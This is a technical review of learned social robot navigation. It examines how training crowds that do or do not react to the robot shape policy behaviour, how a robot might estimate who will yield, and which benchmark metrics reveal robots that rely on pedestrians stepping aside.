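H2INT's result is also hard to attribute to variety. Its training schedule ends with a crowd in which nobody reacts, which is the usual training setup. Shen and colleagues found that average reward rose faster and more steadily with the schedule than without it. They didn't report test results for the policy trained without it, and their other comparisons change only the network, so the same network trained only on pedestrians who never react might have scored as well.

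The order of training may matter more than the variety. When Santjoko and colleagues added weights trained among reactive people to a policy trained among non-reactive people, its success rate among non-reactive people fell to 73.12%. H2INT trained with helpful people first and unhelpful ones last, and kept a success rate of 95%. The two studies used different networks and rewards, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the results are consistent with a policy adapting mostly to the crowd it trained with most recently.

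H2INT also benefits little when people make room. Its average path was 19.77 m at a responsiveness of 0.7 and 20.60 m at zero, a difference of about 4%. Similarly, the GenSafeNav policy trained with non-reactive people had a 2% shorter path when everyone reacted.

### One policy for five kinds of crowd

Santjoko and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison because they changed the training crowd but kept the GenSafeNav network. In addition to the policies trained on reactive and non-reactive crowds, they trained one on all five of their crowds. Unlike Shen and colleagues, they didn't phase out the helpful crowds.

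| Training crowd | Success among non-reactive people | Path among reactive people | Average success, five crowds | Average path, five crowds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 59.52% | 10.66 m | 81.17% | 11.19 m |
| All five | 91.92% | 13.92 m | 96.54% | 14.58 m |
| Non-reactive | 97.20% | 16.19 m | 98.35% | 16.22 m |

Varied training removed most of the reliance. Among non-reactive people, the policy trained in all five crowds closed 86% of the gap in success rate between the other two policies. But it still collided in 7.84% of those runs, compared with 2.80% for the policy trained with non-reactive people. Among reactive people, it closed 41% of the gap in path length.

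Developers can reach almost the same compromise without varied training by scaling Santjoko and colleagues' added weights to a fraction of full strength, which also trades success for shorter routes. Linear interpolation between their results at strengths of 0.2 and 0.6 gives a success rate of about 92.3% among non-reactive people for a path of 13.92 m among reactive ones, almost the same as the policy trained in all five crowds. So varied training seems to have moved the policy along the existing trade-off between safety and distance without improving on it.

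### Why a single policy settles on a compromise

An ORCA pedestrian changes course only when a collision is due within its look-ahead time. Until then, someone who will step aside for the robot walks exactly like someone who won't. If the robot has to choose a route before it can see the difference, its best action is the one with the highest average value:

q × (value if people react) + (1 − q) × (value if they don't)

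Here q is the share of training in which people react. Under Liu and colleagues' reward, pushing through paid only while the collision risk over a run stayed below about 9.5%. Santjoko and colleagues' reactive-trained policy, which does push through, collided in 0.80% of runs among reactive people and 40.48% among non-reactive ones. For a robot that can't tell the two crowds apart, the risk is

0.80% × q + 40.48% × (1 − q)

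which falls below 9.5% only when q is above about 0.78. If half the training runs are in each crowd, the risk is about 21%, and going around is better.

Besides these two options, a trained policy can pass a little closer to people, which shortens its route in every reactive crowd and causes a few more collisions in non-reactive ones. Training settles on the distance where the average gain from passing closer no longer outweighs the average loss. This distance is not ideal for either type of crowd.

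GenSafeNav's safety limit may add to this effect because it caps average intrusion over all training episodes. The policy may therefore intrude more on non-reactive people without exceeding the limit if it intrudes little on reactive ones. Santjoko and colleagues don't report intrusion separately for each crowd, so this explanation is untested.

The policy could in principle avoid the compromise by watching how people move, since GenSafeNav also has a memory. The evidence that it learned to do so is weak. Its path was 1.13 m (7.5%) shorter among reactive people than among non-reactive ones, but the path of the reactive-trained policy, which never had to tell the two apart, also shortened by about 8%. Much of the shortening probably comes from people moving out of the way.

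Planners that don't learn their movements face a similar choice. Some repeatedly solve an optimisation problem over a fixed number of future steps. According to *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), looking only a few steps ahead makes the robot react too late, while looking far ahead makes it too cautious. In the paper's 250 random trials per setting, success at a given number of steps also varied with how cooperative the people were.

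The share of reactive pedestrians in training is an assumption about the people the robot will meet. A robot trained with 80% reactive pedestrians will pass closer to people than one trained with 50%, and no field study has measured what share of real pedestrians react.

### Learning among people from walking videos

Replaying recorded pedestrians avoids having to choose that figure. In *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a simulator from 44 first-person videos of walks through cities. They used 25 for training and 19, from cities not used in training, for testing.

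For each 20-second clip, existing vision models estimate how far away everything is, how the camera moved, which ground is walkable and where each visible person went. The result is a map of the scene and a set of timed paths. Training doesn't require rendering images, because the policy works directly from the map and people's positions and velocities. The training set has 6,075 clips, or 33.8 hours, averaging 15 recorded paths per clip.

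In training, the robot starts near the camera's recorded position and heads for a point at least 15 m further along the camera's route. It can go anywhere, and the map shifts to match its position. The people follow their recorded paths whatever the robot does, so they are non-reactive, though their speeds and crossings are real. The robot earns 5 points for reaching the goal, loses 5 for a collision, and gains half a point per metre of progress.

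Wang and colleagues also trained two versions of the policy in the same scenes with people who can react. In one, people follow the social force model, with their recorded paths as the target. In the other, they follow Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts people's next positions from the recent movements of everyone nearby, including the robot. Wang and colleagues trained this network on the same videos.

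They tested all three policies on 2,155 unseen clips, moving the people in each of the three ways. The table gives success rates, with the share of runs that ended in a collision with a person in brackets. The first row is the version that the paper calls the control:

| Trained among | Tested among replayed people | Tested among social-force people | Tested among Trajectron++ people |
|---|---|---|---|
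| Replayed people | 91.4% (4.4%) | 93.4% (1.8%) | 91.9% (4.1%) |
| Social-force people | 75.6% (21.1%) | 88.7% (7.6%) | 75.5% (21.8%) |
| Trajectron++ people | 90.0% (5.7%) | 93.3% (2.3%) | 91.3% (5.2%) |

The policy trained on replayed pedestrians did slightly better among social-force pedestrians than among replayed ones. Even among social-force pedestrians, it beat the policy trained with them. Yao and colleagues found the same pattern in their cross-test with ORCA pedestrians.

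### Arena and a real robot

Wang and colleagues checked whether the result holds elsewhere using Arena, a separate benchmark with realistic 3D street scenes and simulated pedestrians who follow a social-force model and react to the robot. They trained each policy for longer, 200 million steps, and then tested it on 160 scenarios with up to 14 people. They also ran two of the policies on a Unitree Go2 robot dog, with ten indoor and ten outdoor trials for each.

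| Trained among | Success in Arena | Collisions with people in Arena | Successful trials on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed people | 81.2% | 13.8% | 19 of 20 |
| Trajectron++ people | 70.0% | 20.0% | 15 of 20 |
| Social-force people | 58.1% | 39.4% | not tested |

The social-force-trained policy did worst even though Arena's pedestrians also follow a social force model. They may yield by a different amount than those in its training, and a policy that relies on one amount may fail with another. The robot also averaged only about 0.5 m/s in Arena, compared with 1.28 m/s for the replay-trained policy in the video simulator, so it had less chance of getting out of the way.

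The gap between the replay-trained and Trajectron++ policies is less certain. Their 95% confidence intervals for success rate in Arena overlap slightly (74.5% to 86.5% and 62.5% to 76.6%). On the robot, a difference as large as 19 against 15 would arise by chance about 18% of the time if the policies were equally good. Wang and colleagues report one training run per policy, so some of the difference may also come from random variation between training runs.

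The robot trials used real people in five scripted encounters, and each policy was tested on each encounter twice in each place. A trial failed if the robot hit an obstacle or came within 0.3 m of a person. The trials measure how well the robot avoids people, but they can't show what it would do among passers-by who decide for themselves whether to yield. The replay-trained policy failed only once, indoors, where the robot's 0.5 m/s speed limit left it too little time to get out of an approaching person's way.

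### Real variety or no reason to push?

Wang and colleagues attribute the success of replay to the variety of real motion. Recordings keep people's actual speeds, crossings and ways of yielding, whereas a learned model may smooth out rare behaviour and accumulate errors as it runs. As evidence, they report that collisions fell as they added training video. The policy collided with people in 13.5% of test runs when trained on a quarter of the videos, 5.0% with half of them and 4.4% with all of them.

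The alternative explanation is that any crowd that ignores the robot would have worked, because it removes the incentive to push through. Wang and colleagues' design can't separate the two explanations because replayed people, unlike social-force people, move as real people did and don't react to the robot. To separate them, the study would also need a policy trained in the same scenes among social-force people, with the robot's force on them switched off.

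Their table nevertheless contains evidence for the alternative. Each policy had about 60% fewer collisions with social-force people than with replayed people. With Trajectron++ people, the reduction was less than 10% for the replay-trained and Trajectron++-trained policies, and there was no reduction for the social-force-trained one. Trajectron++ people barely give way, even though the network receives the robot's movements as an input.

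Reliance follows the same order. The last column below compares collision rates in a crowd that never reacts. It divides the rate after training with each kind of person by the rate after training with people who ignore the robot. The ORCA row comes from the cross-test by Yao and colleagues:

| People in training | Share of collisions they prevent | Collisions among non-reactive people, relative to non-reactive training |
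|---|---|---|
| ORCA | about 98% | 17 times |
| Social force | about 60% | 4.8 times |
| Trajectron++ | under 10% | 1.3 times |

The more the simulated people did to prevent collisions, the more the policy depended on them. The ORCA figures come from a different simulator with a denser crowd and a different reward, so the sizes of the effects aren't strictly comparable. But the ordering matches the incentive explanation, and realism doesn't obviously explain it.

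Training on synthetic non-reactive pedestrians can also produce policies that cope with people who react, as Yao and colleagues and Vaglio and colleagues showed. Arena allows a more direct, though messy, comparison. Wang and colleagues used it to test Liu and colleagues' 2022 policy, which was trained among ORCA pedestrians who ignored the robot. The policy collided with people in 11.2% of runs, less often than the replay-trained policy. But it hit walls in 34.4%, probably because its training square had none, and ran out of time in 19.4%. Runs that end early at a wall give the robot fewer chances to hit a person, so the 11.2% figure makes the policy look safer around people than it is.

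Yielding explains less of the gap between replay and Trajectron++, since neither crowd gives way much. Variety in real pedestrian motion may account for some of the 11 points between them in Arena, but almost half of those points come from wall collisions and timeouts, which have little obvious connection with how realistically people walk. The extra video added new streets and layouts as well as new people, so its benefit may not come from human motion alone.

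The pedestrians' lack of reaction probably explains most of the advantage over social-force training. Realistic motion plausibly helps too, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the comparison with Trajectron++.

### What recordings carry over

Replayed pedestrians reacted to the person holding the camera. If a pedestrian stepped aside for that person, the pedestrian steps aside at the same place and moment in every replay, even if the robot is elsewhere. A robot that stays on the camera's route could therefore benefit from gaps that opened for a human.

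Wang and colleagues limit this by randomly shifting the robot's start and goal by up to 2 m during training. Without the shifts, the robot spent 0.58 s per run within 1.2 m of people, compared with 0.19 s with them, although its success rate fell by only a point. The gaps aren't dependable in any case, since a robot that followed the camera's exact path would have collided in 28% of the test clips, mostly with people. These collisions may be due to errors in the reconstructed paths or to the difference in shape between a robot and a walker.

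A robot trained among recorded pedestrians never learns to open a gap by edging forward, as in other non-reactive crowds. It may also learn not to wait, since the replayed people walk into it when it stops. Malmir and colleagues argue that these collisions discourage stopping, even though a brief stop is the safer way to fail among real people.

The replay-trained policy didn't take the long detours seen in the 12 m square. In the test clips, the straight-line distance was about 93% of the distance the robot travelled. But the clips show an average of only 2.3 people at a time, compared with 20 in the square, so the robot seldom had much to go around. Nobody has yet tested a replay-trained policy in a crowd dense enough to show whether it would take the same detours as other policies trained among people who never react.

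## Can a robot learn to tell who will give way?

Training with varied pedestrians leads to a compromise because the policy has to choose a route before it knows who will step aside. A robot that knew this could pass close to people who make room and keep clear of the rest. Santjoko and colleagues built a system that guesses who will give way from each person's movements. Other researchers let the robot ask people to move, by beeping or speaking. Both approaches help in simulation, but there is little evidence that either works with real pedestrians.

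### Why a wider margin is not enough

GenSafeNav already widens its margin around anyone whose movements it predicts badly. But as Santjoko and colleagues argue, prediction error can't distinguish yielding from danger. It measures how far someone is from their predicted position, but not in which direction. Suppose GenSafeNav predicts that someone will walk straight ahead, and a second later they are 40 cm to the left of the predicted position. They have made room if the robot planned to pass on the right, but they are in its way if it planned to pass on the left. The error is 40 cm either way, so the margin widens by the same amount.

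GenSafeNav's margin can grow by 9 cm with each missed forecast. Someone who sidesteps at 0.4 m/s for a second clears 40 cm of floor. If the forecast misses at all four time steps in that second, the margin grows by 36 cm and covers nearly all of that space. The forecasts would probably catch up sooner, so the robot would lose less space, but it would lose it just when it could use the gap.

### One policy with an adjustable correction

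Santjoko and colleagues call their method reactivity-conditioned residual adaptation (RCRA). It starts with a cautious policy, trained among non-reactive people and then frozen, and a small set of added weights trained among reactive people. Both appeared in the cross-tests. A third training stage produces an estimator that predicts whether each person reacts to the robot.

The added weights use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to modify a large network by training few new numbers. For a layer whose weights form a matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns, the correction is a column of m numbers, A, multiplied by a row of n numbers, B. Training therefore sets m + n numbers instead of m × n, or 512 instead of 65,536 for a 256 by 256 layer. Santjoko and colleagues correct only the layers that relate people to the robot and those that choose its action, and leave the layers that represent how people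 affect one another unchanged.

As the robot drives, each corrected layer uses the weights

W = W₀ + κAB

where κ (kappa) is a scale between 0 and 1. At 0 the robot follows the cautious policy, and at 1 it applies the whole correction. The cross-test with added weights held κ fixed for an entire run, whereas RCRA recalculates it at every time step.

To do so, it first gives each person within range a weight:

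w = (1 − d/R) × cos(ψ/2)

Here d is the person's distance from the robot, R is the 5 m sensing range, and ψ is the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of the person. The second factor is 1 for someone straight ahead, 0.71 for someone directly to the side and 0 for someone behind. The scale is then the weighted average of the estimates b, each of which is the probability that a person reacts:

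κ = Σ(w × b) / Σw

The full formula adds a tiny constant to the numerator and denominator, so κ is 1 when nobody is in range and the robot drives efficiently across an empty floor.

Suppose a non-reactive person is 1.5 m straight ahead and a reactive person is 3 m away, 60 degrees to one side. The estimator gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 of being reactive.

| Person | Distance factor | Bearing factor | Weight | Estimate |
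|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reactive, 1.5 m ahead | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.1 |
| Reactive, 3 m away at 60° | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.346 | 0.9 |

The scale is (0.700 × 0.1 + 0.346 × 0.9) / (0.700 + 0.346), or about 0.36. If the two people swap places, it rises to 0.64. An unweighted average would be 0.5 both times, even though the person with the larger weight has changed.

A developer can shift this balance with a setting η (eta), which turns κ into

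ηκ / (ηκ + (1 − η)(1 − κ))

At η = 0.5, the value used in the main experiments, κ stays the same. In the example, η = 0.3 lowers κ from 0.36 to 0.20, and η = 0.7 raises it to 0.57.

The weakness of averaging is that several people who give way can outweigh one who won't. If the example had four reactive people instead of one, all 2.5 m away and 45 degrees off the robot's heading, each with an estimate of 0.9, the scale would be 0.68, even though the person 1.5 m ahead still wouldn't move. Because the whole network shares one scale, the robot also can't be bold towards one person and cautious towards their neighbour.

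### Guessing from the way people move

The estimator is a Transformer, a type of neural network that handles sequences well. It takes in the robot's own state and about two seconds of movement for everyone nearby. It learned from the simulator's record of who was reacting.

Once the estimator controls κ, the robot drives differently and meets people in situations missing from the training data. This cut the estimator's accuracy to 77.27%. Santjoko and colleagues ran the robot with the estimator controlling κ, labelled the situations it encountered, added them to the training data and retrained the estimator. Three rounds of this procedure, known as DAgger, raised accuracy to 84.78%.

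They compared the estimator with behavior-driven danger signaling (BDDS), a Bayesian method from Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick (2021), in *Toward Safe and Efficient Human–Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling*. BDDS assumes that a person picks the action with the lowest cost, where

cost = (cost of not getting to the goal) + β × (cost of being near the robot)

and β is either 0, for someone who ignores the danger, or 1, for someone who takes it into account. After each step, the robot works out how likely the person's action was under each value and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. If it starts at 50% and sees a swerve that is three times as likely from someone who reacts, its belief rises to 75%. A second such swerve takes it to 90%. If the person is far away, both values of β predict nearly the same action and the belief hardly moves.

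This calculation requires knowing where the person is going, since a turn towards a shop door could look like a swerve to avoid the robot. It also models only one person and one robot, so it can count a step around another pedestrian as a response to the robot. The learned estimator doesn't require people's goals as input, and it accounts for nearby pedestrians.

| Crowd | BDDS accuracy | Learned estimator accuracy |
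|---|---|---|
| All non-reactive | 72.6% | 87.4% |
| All reactive | 72.5% | 90.4% |
| Half reactive, mixed together | 72.8% | 84.6% |
| Separate areas | 72.1% | 84.4% |
| People switch at random | 70.8% | 77.1% |
| Average | 72.16% | 84.78% |

The crowd where people switch is the hardest for the learned estimator, probably because its evidence goes out of date. With a 5% chance of switching at every step, about 30% of people change at least once within the two seconds of data it uses.

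These percentages count every observed person at every time step equally, so a mistake about someone 4 m away weighs as much as one about someone in the robot's path. If the estimator wrongly classes someone as reactive, the robot may drive at a person who keeps walking. In the example, wrongly giving the person ahead an estimate of 0.9 raises the scale from 0.36 to 0.9. If the estimator wrongly classes someone as non-reactive, the robot takes an unnecessary detour. A developer who cares more about avoiding collisions than detours can lower η.

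Averaged over the five crowds, the learned estimator wrongly predicted cooperation in 7.42% of cases, against 13.04% for BDDS, and wrongly predicted non-cooperation in 7.80%, against 14.80%. Replacing BDDS with the learned estimator, with everything else unchanged, cut collisions in the three mixed crowds from 6.56% to 4.85% and shortened the average path from 14.10 m to 13.58 m.

### Real people in recordings

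Santjoko and colleagues also tested both estimators on PeRoI's recordings of people passing a moving robot dog. They used the avoidance label as a stand-in for reactive (59 people) and the neutrality label as a stand-in for non-reactive (149 people). Always answering "non-reactive" would be right 72% of the time, so they used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two groups, which would be 50% for that answer. The learned estimator scored 73.0% and BDDS 68.8%, even though BDDS was given each person's final position as a stand-in for their goal.

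The test used 30% of the people, about 18 of whom avoided the robot. Classifying one more of them correctly adds almost 3 points to balanced accuracy, so the 4.2-point gap amounts to one or two people. The estimator was also a smaller version trained on the rest of the PeRoI recordings, so its score can't show whether an estimator trained in simulation would recognise real people who yield.

### What the estimates gain

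In crowds where everyone behaves alike, RCRA performs nearly as well as the policy suited to that crowd. Among non-reactive people it succeeded in 95.52% of runs, 1.7 points below the cautious policy. Among reactive people its path averaged 11.01 m, 0.35 m longer than the reactive-trained policy's. The policy trained in all five crowds did worse than RCRA in both crowds.

The results are less favourable to RCRA in the three crowds that mix both kinds of people. The table averages over these crowds. It includes runs in which Santjoko and colleagues held the scale fixed, and runs in which the simulator gave the robot information about who would react.

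| Setting | Success | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious policy (scale 0) | 98.19% | 16.13 m |
| Scale fixed at 0.2 | 97.55% | 14.43 m |
| Policy trained in all five crowds | 97.09% | 14.65 m |
| RCRA with true labels | 96.43% | 13.50 m |
| RCRA with the learned estimator | 95.15% | 13.58 m |
| Scale fixed at 0.6 | 93.28% | 12.52 m |

Interpolating between the two fixed settings suggests that a fixed scale of just under 0.4 would give the same path as RCRA and succeed in about 95.7% of runs. So in these crowds, adjusting the scale from estimates did no better than keeping it fixed. With true labels, adjusting the scale has an advantage of about one point over a fixed scale. The estimates are therefore part of the problem, and another part may be that a single scale applies to everyone nearby.

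But a fixed scale of 0.4 would do badly in a crowd where nobody reacts. Interpolating again gives a collision rate of about 11.5%, compared with 4.48% for RCRA. RCRA's main benefit seems to come from recognising what sort of crowd it is in, more than from telling neighbours apart.

Santjoko and colleagues also used the scale to control a conventional optimisation-based planner. The planner kept an extra 0.5 × (1 − κ) metres from people, on top of the margin for prediction error, so its clearance depended on whether they were likely to yield. Given true labels, it succeeded in every run among reactive people but in only 69.44% among non-reactive ones, because it was poor at getting around people even when it knew they wouldn't move.

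Shi and colleagues built a related system in March 2026. A Transformer classifies each person as cooperative or not, and the planner keeps further from those who aren't. The label also informs how many steps ahead it plans. They tested it among 20 people, of whom none, 5 or 10 were cooperative, against Liu and colleagues' 2022 policy:

| Cooperative people | Collisions, Shi and colleagues | Collisions, Liu and colleagues (2022) |
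|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| 5 of 20 | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 10 of 20 | 2.8% | 5.6% |

Their robot reached its goal more often in all three crowds, mostly because it rarely ran out of time. But it was within the safety distance of someone in 20% to 26% of time steps, about twice as often as the older policy. Shi and colleagues don't report their classifier's accuracy or a run without it, so the contribution of the labels is unknown.

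### The robot trials used the answers

RCRA, the adaptive policy, succeeded in all 30 trials on the Jackal robot, using labels that identified who would react. The trials show that its adjustable correction works on hardware. The correction's scale fell from about 1 towards 0 as the one non-reactive pedestrian came close, and the robot's path was 26.3% shorter than the cautious policy's. The learned estimator has not yet steered a real robot.

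The estimator could do worse in the real world than in simulation. Santjoko and colleagues say it is sensitive to measurement noise and to differences between simulated and real motion. They suggest adding body orientation and gaze, which could indicate whether someone has seen the robot before they change course. The estimator also learned from people who either react fully or not at all. Its output is a confidence level, so a value of 0.5 means that the person could equally be either kind, and it can't represent someone who moves half as far as necessary.

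### Asking people to move

A robot that can't tell whether someone will yield can try to influence whether they do. In *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (2018), Che, Okamura and Sadigh combined a robot's movements with explicit signals, which people felt through a wearable device as they crossed the robot's path at right angles.

*L2B* ("learning to balance"; Nishimura and Yonetani, 2020) was an early paper in which a robot learned by trial and error when to signal. At each step the robot moves in one of eight directions, with or without a beep, or stands still. A beep affects people within a metre in front of the robot. The robot loses up to 0.2 points for beeping, more when the nearest person is closer, and 0.25 for a collision. Without the beeping penalty, it would have little reason not to beep constantly.

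They trained two versions of Chen and colleagues' SARL network, one with the beep and one without, and tested each in 500 runs per crowd size:

| People | Success with beep | Success without | Collisions with beep | Collisions without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.8% | 96.6% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 92.2% | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| 15 | 88.0% | 77.8% | 11.8% | 6.4% |
| 20 | 90.6% | 70.0% | 9.4% | 18.4% |

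The beep almost eliminated timeouts, which ended 15.8% of the silent robot's runs among 15 people. It did not make the robot safer overall, and among 10 or 15 people the beeping robot collided nearly twice as often as the silent one. Nishimura and Yonetani also found that too much beeping in the densest crowd led to confusion and collisions, because people had nowhere to go.

Simulated pedestrians in L2B always yield when the robot beeps within range of them, moving directly away from it at between about 0.24 and 0.40 m/s. A policy trained this way could learn to beep and drive on, and Nishimura and Yonetani did not test theirs among people who ignore the sound.

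Two follow-ups in 2022 kept the same assumption. In *Learning to Socially Navigate in Pedestrian-rich Environments with Interaction Capacity*, Qiu, Yao and colleagues labelled 10,000 simulated situations by hand according to whether a beep was appropriate. They trained a network on the labels, then trained the robot's movements around it. In one layout with eight people, success rose from 66.8% without beeping to 88.4%, with a beep in 9.7% of steps. A crude rule that beeped whenever anyone came within a metre reached 95.6%, but it beeped in 62.4% of steps. Frequent beeping can work well in such a simulation because the simulated people always obey and never get annoyed.

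*Reinforcement Learning based Voice Interaction to Clear Path for Robots*, by Ma, Gao and colleagues, applied the idea to lifts, where people often block the door although there is space behind them. With seven people inside, the robot with a voice got in every time, while a SARL robot without one got in 66% of the time. The two robots also used different networks, so the difference can't be attributed to the voice alone. In a real lift, the robot with a voice entered silently when the way was clear and spoke when people blocked it, but these were demonstrations with no success rates.

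Real people do respond to such requests, as the delivery robots in Seoul showed, but they don't always like them. In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024), 21 participants found a robot's spoken requests for help clear, but 16 commented on rudeness, and one felt blamed for being in the robot's way. People who depend on a robot may feel differently about its requests. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), blind people who used a guide robot for three weeks increasingly agreed that it should ask others to move.

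Field recordings exist, but the robot's effect on pedestrians is hard to separate from its operator's. In *ACME* (2026), operators at two sites used "Excuse me" or "Please give way" in crowded scenes and a plain announcement of the robot's presence in emptier ones. Pedestrians responded mainly to the human operator, who was physically connected to the robot.

A signal can also help the robot find out who will yield. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues designed BDDS around this idea because they consider it implausible to learn a person's behaviour by watching alone. In their simulation of one car and one pedestrian, the car flashes its high beams when the predicted risk of collision reaches its limit of 10%. A pedestrian who had not noticed the car but cares about the danger runs back to the pavement, and the car continues. One who doesn't care keeps walking, and the car stops. Santjoko and colleagues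 tested BDDS without its signal, so the 72.16% accuracy measures only how well it works by observation.

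## Which tests reveal a policy that relies on people giving way?

A policy that relies on people giving way can score well on the usual measures, because they record the outcome of an encounter but not who did the avoiding. Suppose a robot and a pedestrian, each with a radius of 0.3 m, head straight for each other and pass with 10 cm between them. Their centres must then be 0.7 m apart sideways. The robot could move 0.6 m aside and the person 0.1 m, or the reverse. Both runs succeed with the same smallest gap, but the robot that moves only 0.1 m has a shorter path and arrives sooner, so it scores better.

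### What the common scores record

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) suggests measures including the number of collisions, the time to the goal, the minimum distance to a person and the minimum time to collision. Time to collision assumes that the robot and the people keep moving in a straight line, so its minimum depends on how late someone turned, not on whether the robot or the person did.

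Some newer measures come closer. *RESONATE* (2026), a testbed for service robots, uses six measures of social behaviour, one of them based on "social work", a quantity from the social force model. *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025) defines it as

social work = (forces acting on the robot) + Σ (force the robot exerts on each person)

with the size of each force added up over the whole path, for people within 5 m. Because the two sides go into one sum, the total can't show which of them gave way. Even the forces on people, taken alone, depend mainly on how near the robot was, and a person who steps aside early lowers them.

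A robot that stays farther from people can also divert them more. Agrawal and colleagues simulated each scene with and without the robot's repulsive force and measured how far people's paths changed. They used the Fréchet distance, roughly the largest gap between two paths when a point moves along each in order. On a simulated pavement, a conventional planner's closest distance to anyone averaged 1.63 m, and it changed people's paths by 0.76 m. A policy trained with a penalty for diverting people came closer, at 1.42 m, but changed their paths by only 0.69 m. The differences were larger at a crossing, where another conventional planner kept 1.58 m away and changed paths by 1.57 m, while the trained policy kept 1.42 m away and changed them by 1.25 m. Only the pavement result was statistically significant.

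### PopNavShift: the same episode without the robot

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PopNavShift*, measure pedestrian burden as time. They run an episode twice, with the same people, starting positions and floor, once with the robot and once without. A person's added travel time is

added time = (time to the goal with the robot) − (time to the goal without it)

The time each person loses is averaged over everyone in a scene and also over the worst-affected tenth. If nine of ten people each lose 0.2 s and the other loses 6 s, the worst-tenth figure is 6 s, but the mean is only 0.78 s and hides that person's long delay.

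The experiment covers 312 episodes on pavements, at crossings and bottlenecks, in head-on meetings and around fixed obstructions, with free widths from 1.8 m to 4.2 m. Tan and colleagues ran each episode with every combination of eight simulated populations and three hand-written controllers, which makes 7,488 robot runs. Another 2,496 runs without a robot, one for each episode and population, serve as baselines for all three controllers.

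The populations come from 600 invented personas. For each one, the language model Gemini 3.7 Flash chose how the person would act, such as by slowing, yielding or making a detour, in eight encounters with a robot. A fixed formula then turned these choices into seven settings, including walking speed, preferred clearance, readiness to yield and a reaction delay of 0.15 to 1.2 s.

The controllers differ in how they share out the avoiding. The reactive controller adjusts only when a conflict is imminent, the early-yielding one pulls aside and waits, and Robot-ORCA makes its half of each change. Over all populations, they scored as follows:

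| Controller | Success | Robot's travel time | Minimum clearance | Mean added time per person | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 90.3% | 22.9 s | 0.70 m | 1.25 s | 5.13 s |
| Early yielding | 81.5% | 28.4 s | 0.70 m | 1.06 s | 4.42 s |
| Robot-ORCA | 87.8% | 24.2 s | 0.73 m | 0.65 s | 2.80 s |

The reactive controller has the highest success rate and the fastest robot, and its clearance is within 3 cm of the best. But it delays people almost twice as long as Robot-ORCA does. A developer who looked only at the first three columns of results would probably choose it.

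The burden on pedestrians also depends more on who they are than the robot's travel time does. Tan and colleagues gave a deadline to 202 personas who were in little or no hurry and changed nothing else. They then compared the controllers two at a time in each type of scene. The deadline reversed which controller ranked better in 8.6% of comparisons by the robot's travel time, 22.4% by mean pedestrian delay, and 23.9% by worst-tenth delay. It shortened people's delays under the reactive controller and Robot-ORCA but lengthened them under early yielding.

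Part of this difference may come from scale. The controllers' average delays differ by 0.2 to 0.6 s, while the robot's travel times differ by 1.3 to 5.5 s, so a small change can more easily reverse a ranking by delay. Tan and colleagues treat delays within 0.02 s of each other as ties, but some reversals could still be too small for a pedestrian to notice. But the pattern held with a second model of pedestrian motion, where mean-delay rankings reversed in 35.2% of comparisons and travel-time rankings in 2.4%.

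The people in this experiment are synthetic, and nobody has checked the language model's answers against the movements of real people with the same traits. The results therefore can't predict how commuters or cautious walkers in a particular city would fare. Tan and colleagues also didn't test any learned policies. Their results show that burden can distinguish controllers that score alike on other measures, but it is an inference that burden would also distinguish a policy trained with reactive pedestrians from one trained with non-reactive pedestrians.

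Added time can miss a policy that relies on people giving way. A person who moves 0.6 m aside over three metres of walking, then drifts back over the next three, walks about 12 cm further, which adds a tenth of a second at a normal pace. On an open floor, a robot could make everyone it meets step aside and add almost nothing to their travel times, yet it would hit anyone who didn't. Added time therefore measures inconvenience but is a poor measure of the risk when people don't cooperate. Agrawal and colleagues' path deviation metric would detect the sidestep.

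### What benchmarks assume about people

*SocNavBench* (Biswas, Wang and colleagues, 2021) replays recorded pedestrians in 33 episodes, with an average of 44 people in each. When the robot hits someone, the simulator logs a collision and the person walks on. This would expose a policy that relies on people giving way.

SA-CADRL, a learned method, is a likely example from the benchmark's own results. It had the shortest average path and the fastest time of the four planners tested, but collided with people in 14 of the 33 episodes. Its developers had tested it among two or four agents that all followed the same policy. Reliance on others giving way is one possible cause among several. Biswas and colleagues suggest that it met situations missing from its training, and its network takes in only the three nearest people. ORCA collided in 8 episodes, even after the researchers had reset it to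 do all the avoiding, because it turned too late.

In tight spaces, replay can penalize a robot for acceptable behavior. Biswas and colleagues describe a person walking down the middle of a supermarket aisle, who would normally move over for someone coming the other way. A robot that relies on this is behaving acceptably, but in replay it collides with the person. Replay also can't measure the burden on pedestrians, because the robot never delays them. Biswas and colleagues use closeness and time to collision as substitutes, reasoning that a robot that cuts in front of a recorded person would probably have made a real one change course.

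Arena's simulated pedestrians react to the robot. *Arena 3.0* (2024) added social forces between people and robots, and *Demonstrating Arena 5.0* (Shcherbyna, Kästner and colleagues, 2026) builds on HuNavSim and other social-force models. If these pedestrians step aside, a robot that pushes ahead arrives sooner and scores no worse on most of the measures. Arena 5.0 also counts a run as successful if it has fewer than two collisions, so a robot could hit something once in every run and still have a 100% success rate. Its listed measures don't include pedestrian delay or detour. The measure that comes closest to revealing this behaviour is the share of the path that the robot spends moving straight towards a pedestrian.

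Arena is therefore more likely to reward a policy that relies on people giving way than to expose it, but this depends on how much Arena's simulated people yield. Wang and colleagues trained a policy among social-force pedestrians, and it still collided with people in 39.4% of its Arena runs. Users can also add people who run towards the robot or obstruct it, which would make the test harsher.

The benchmark in *Beyond Isolation* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a similar weakness. Its pedestrians follow set routes but avoid obstacles, and its score for social behaviour is the share of time steps the robot spends within 1.2 m of someone. A robot can therefore get a perfect score by making people detour far enough around it.

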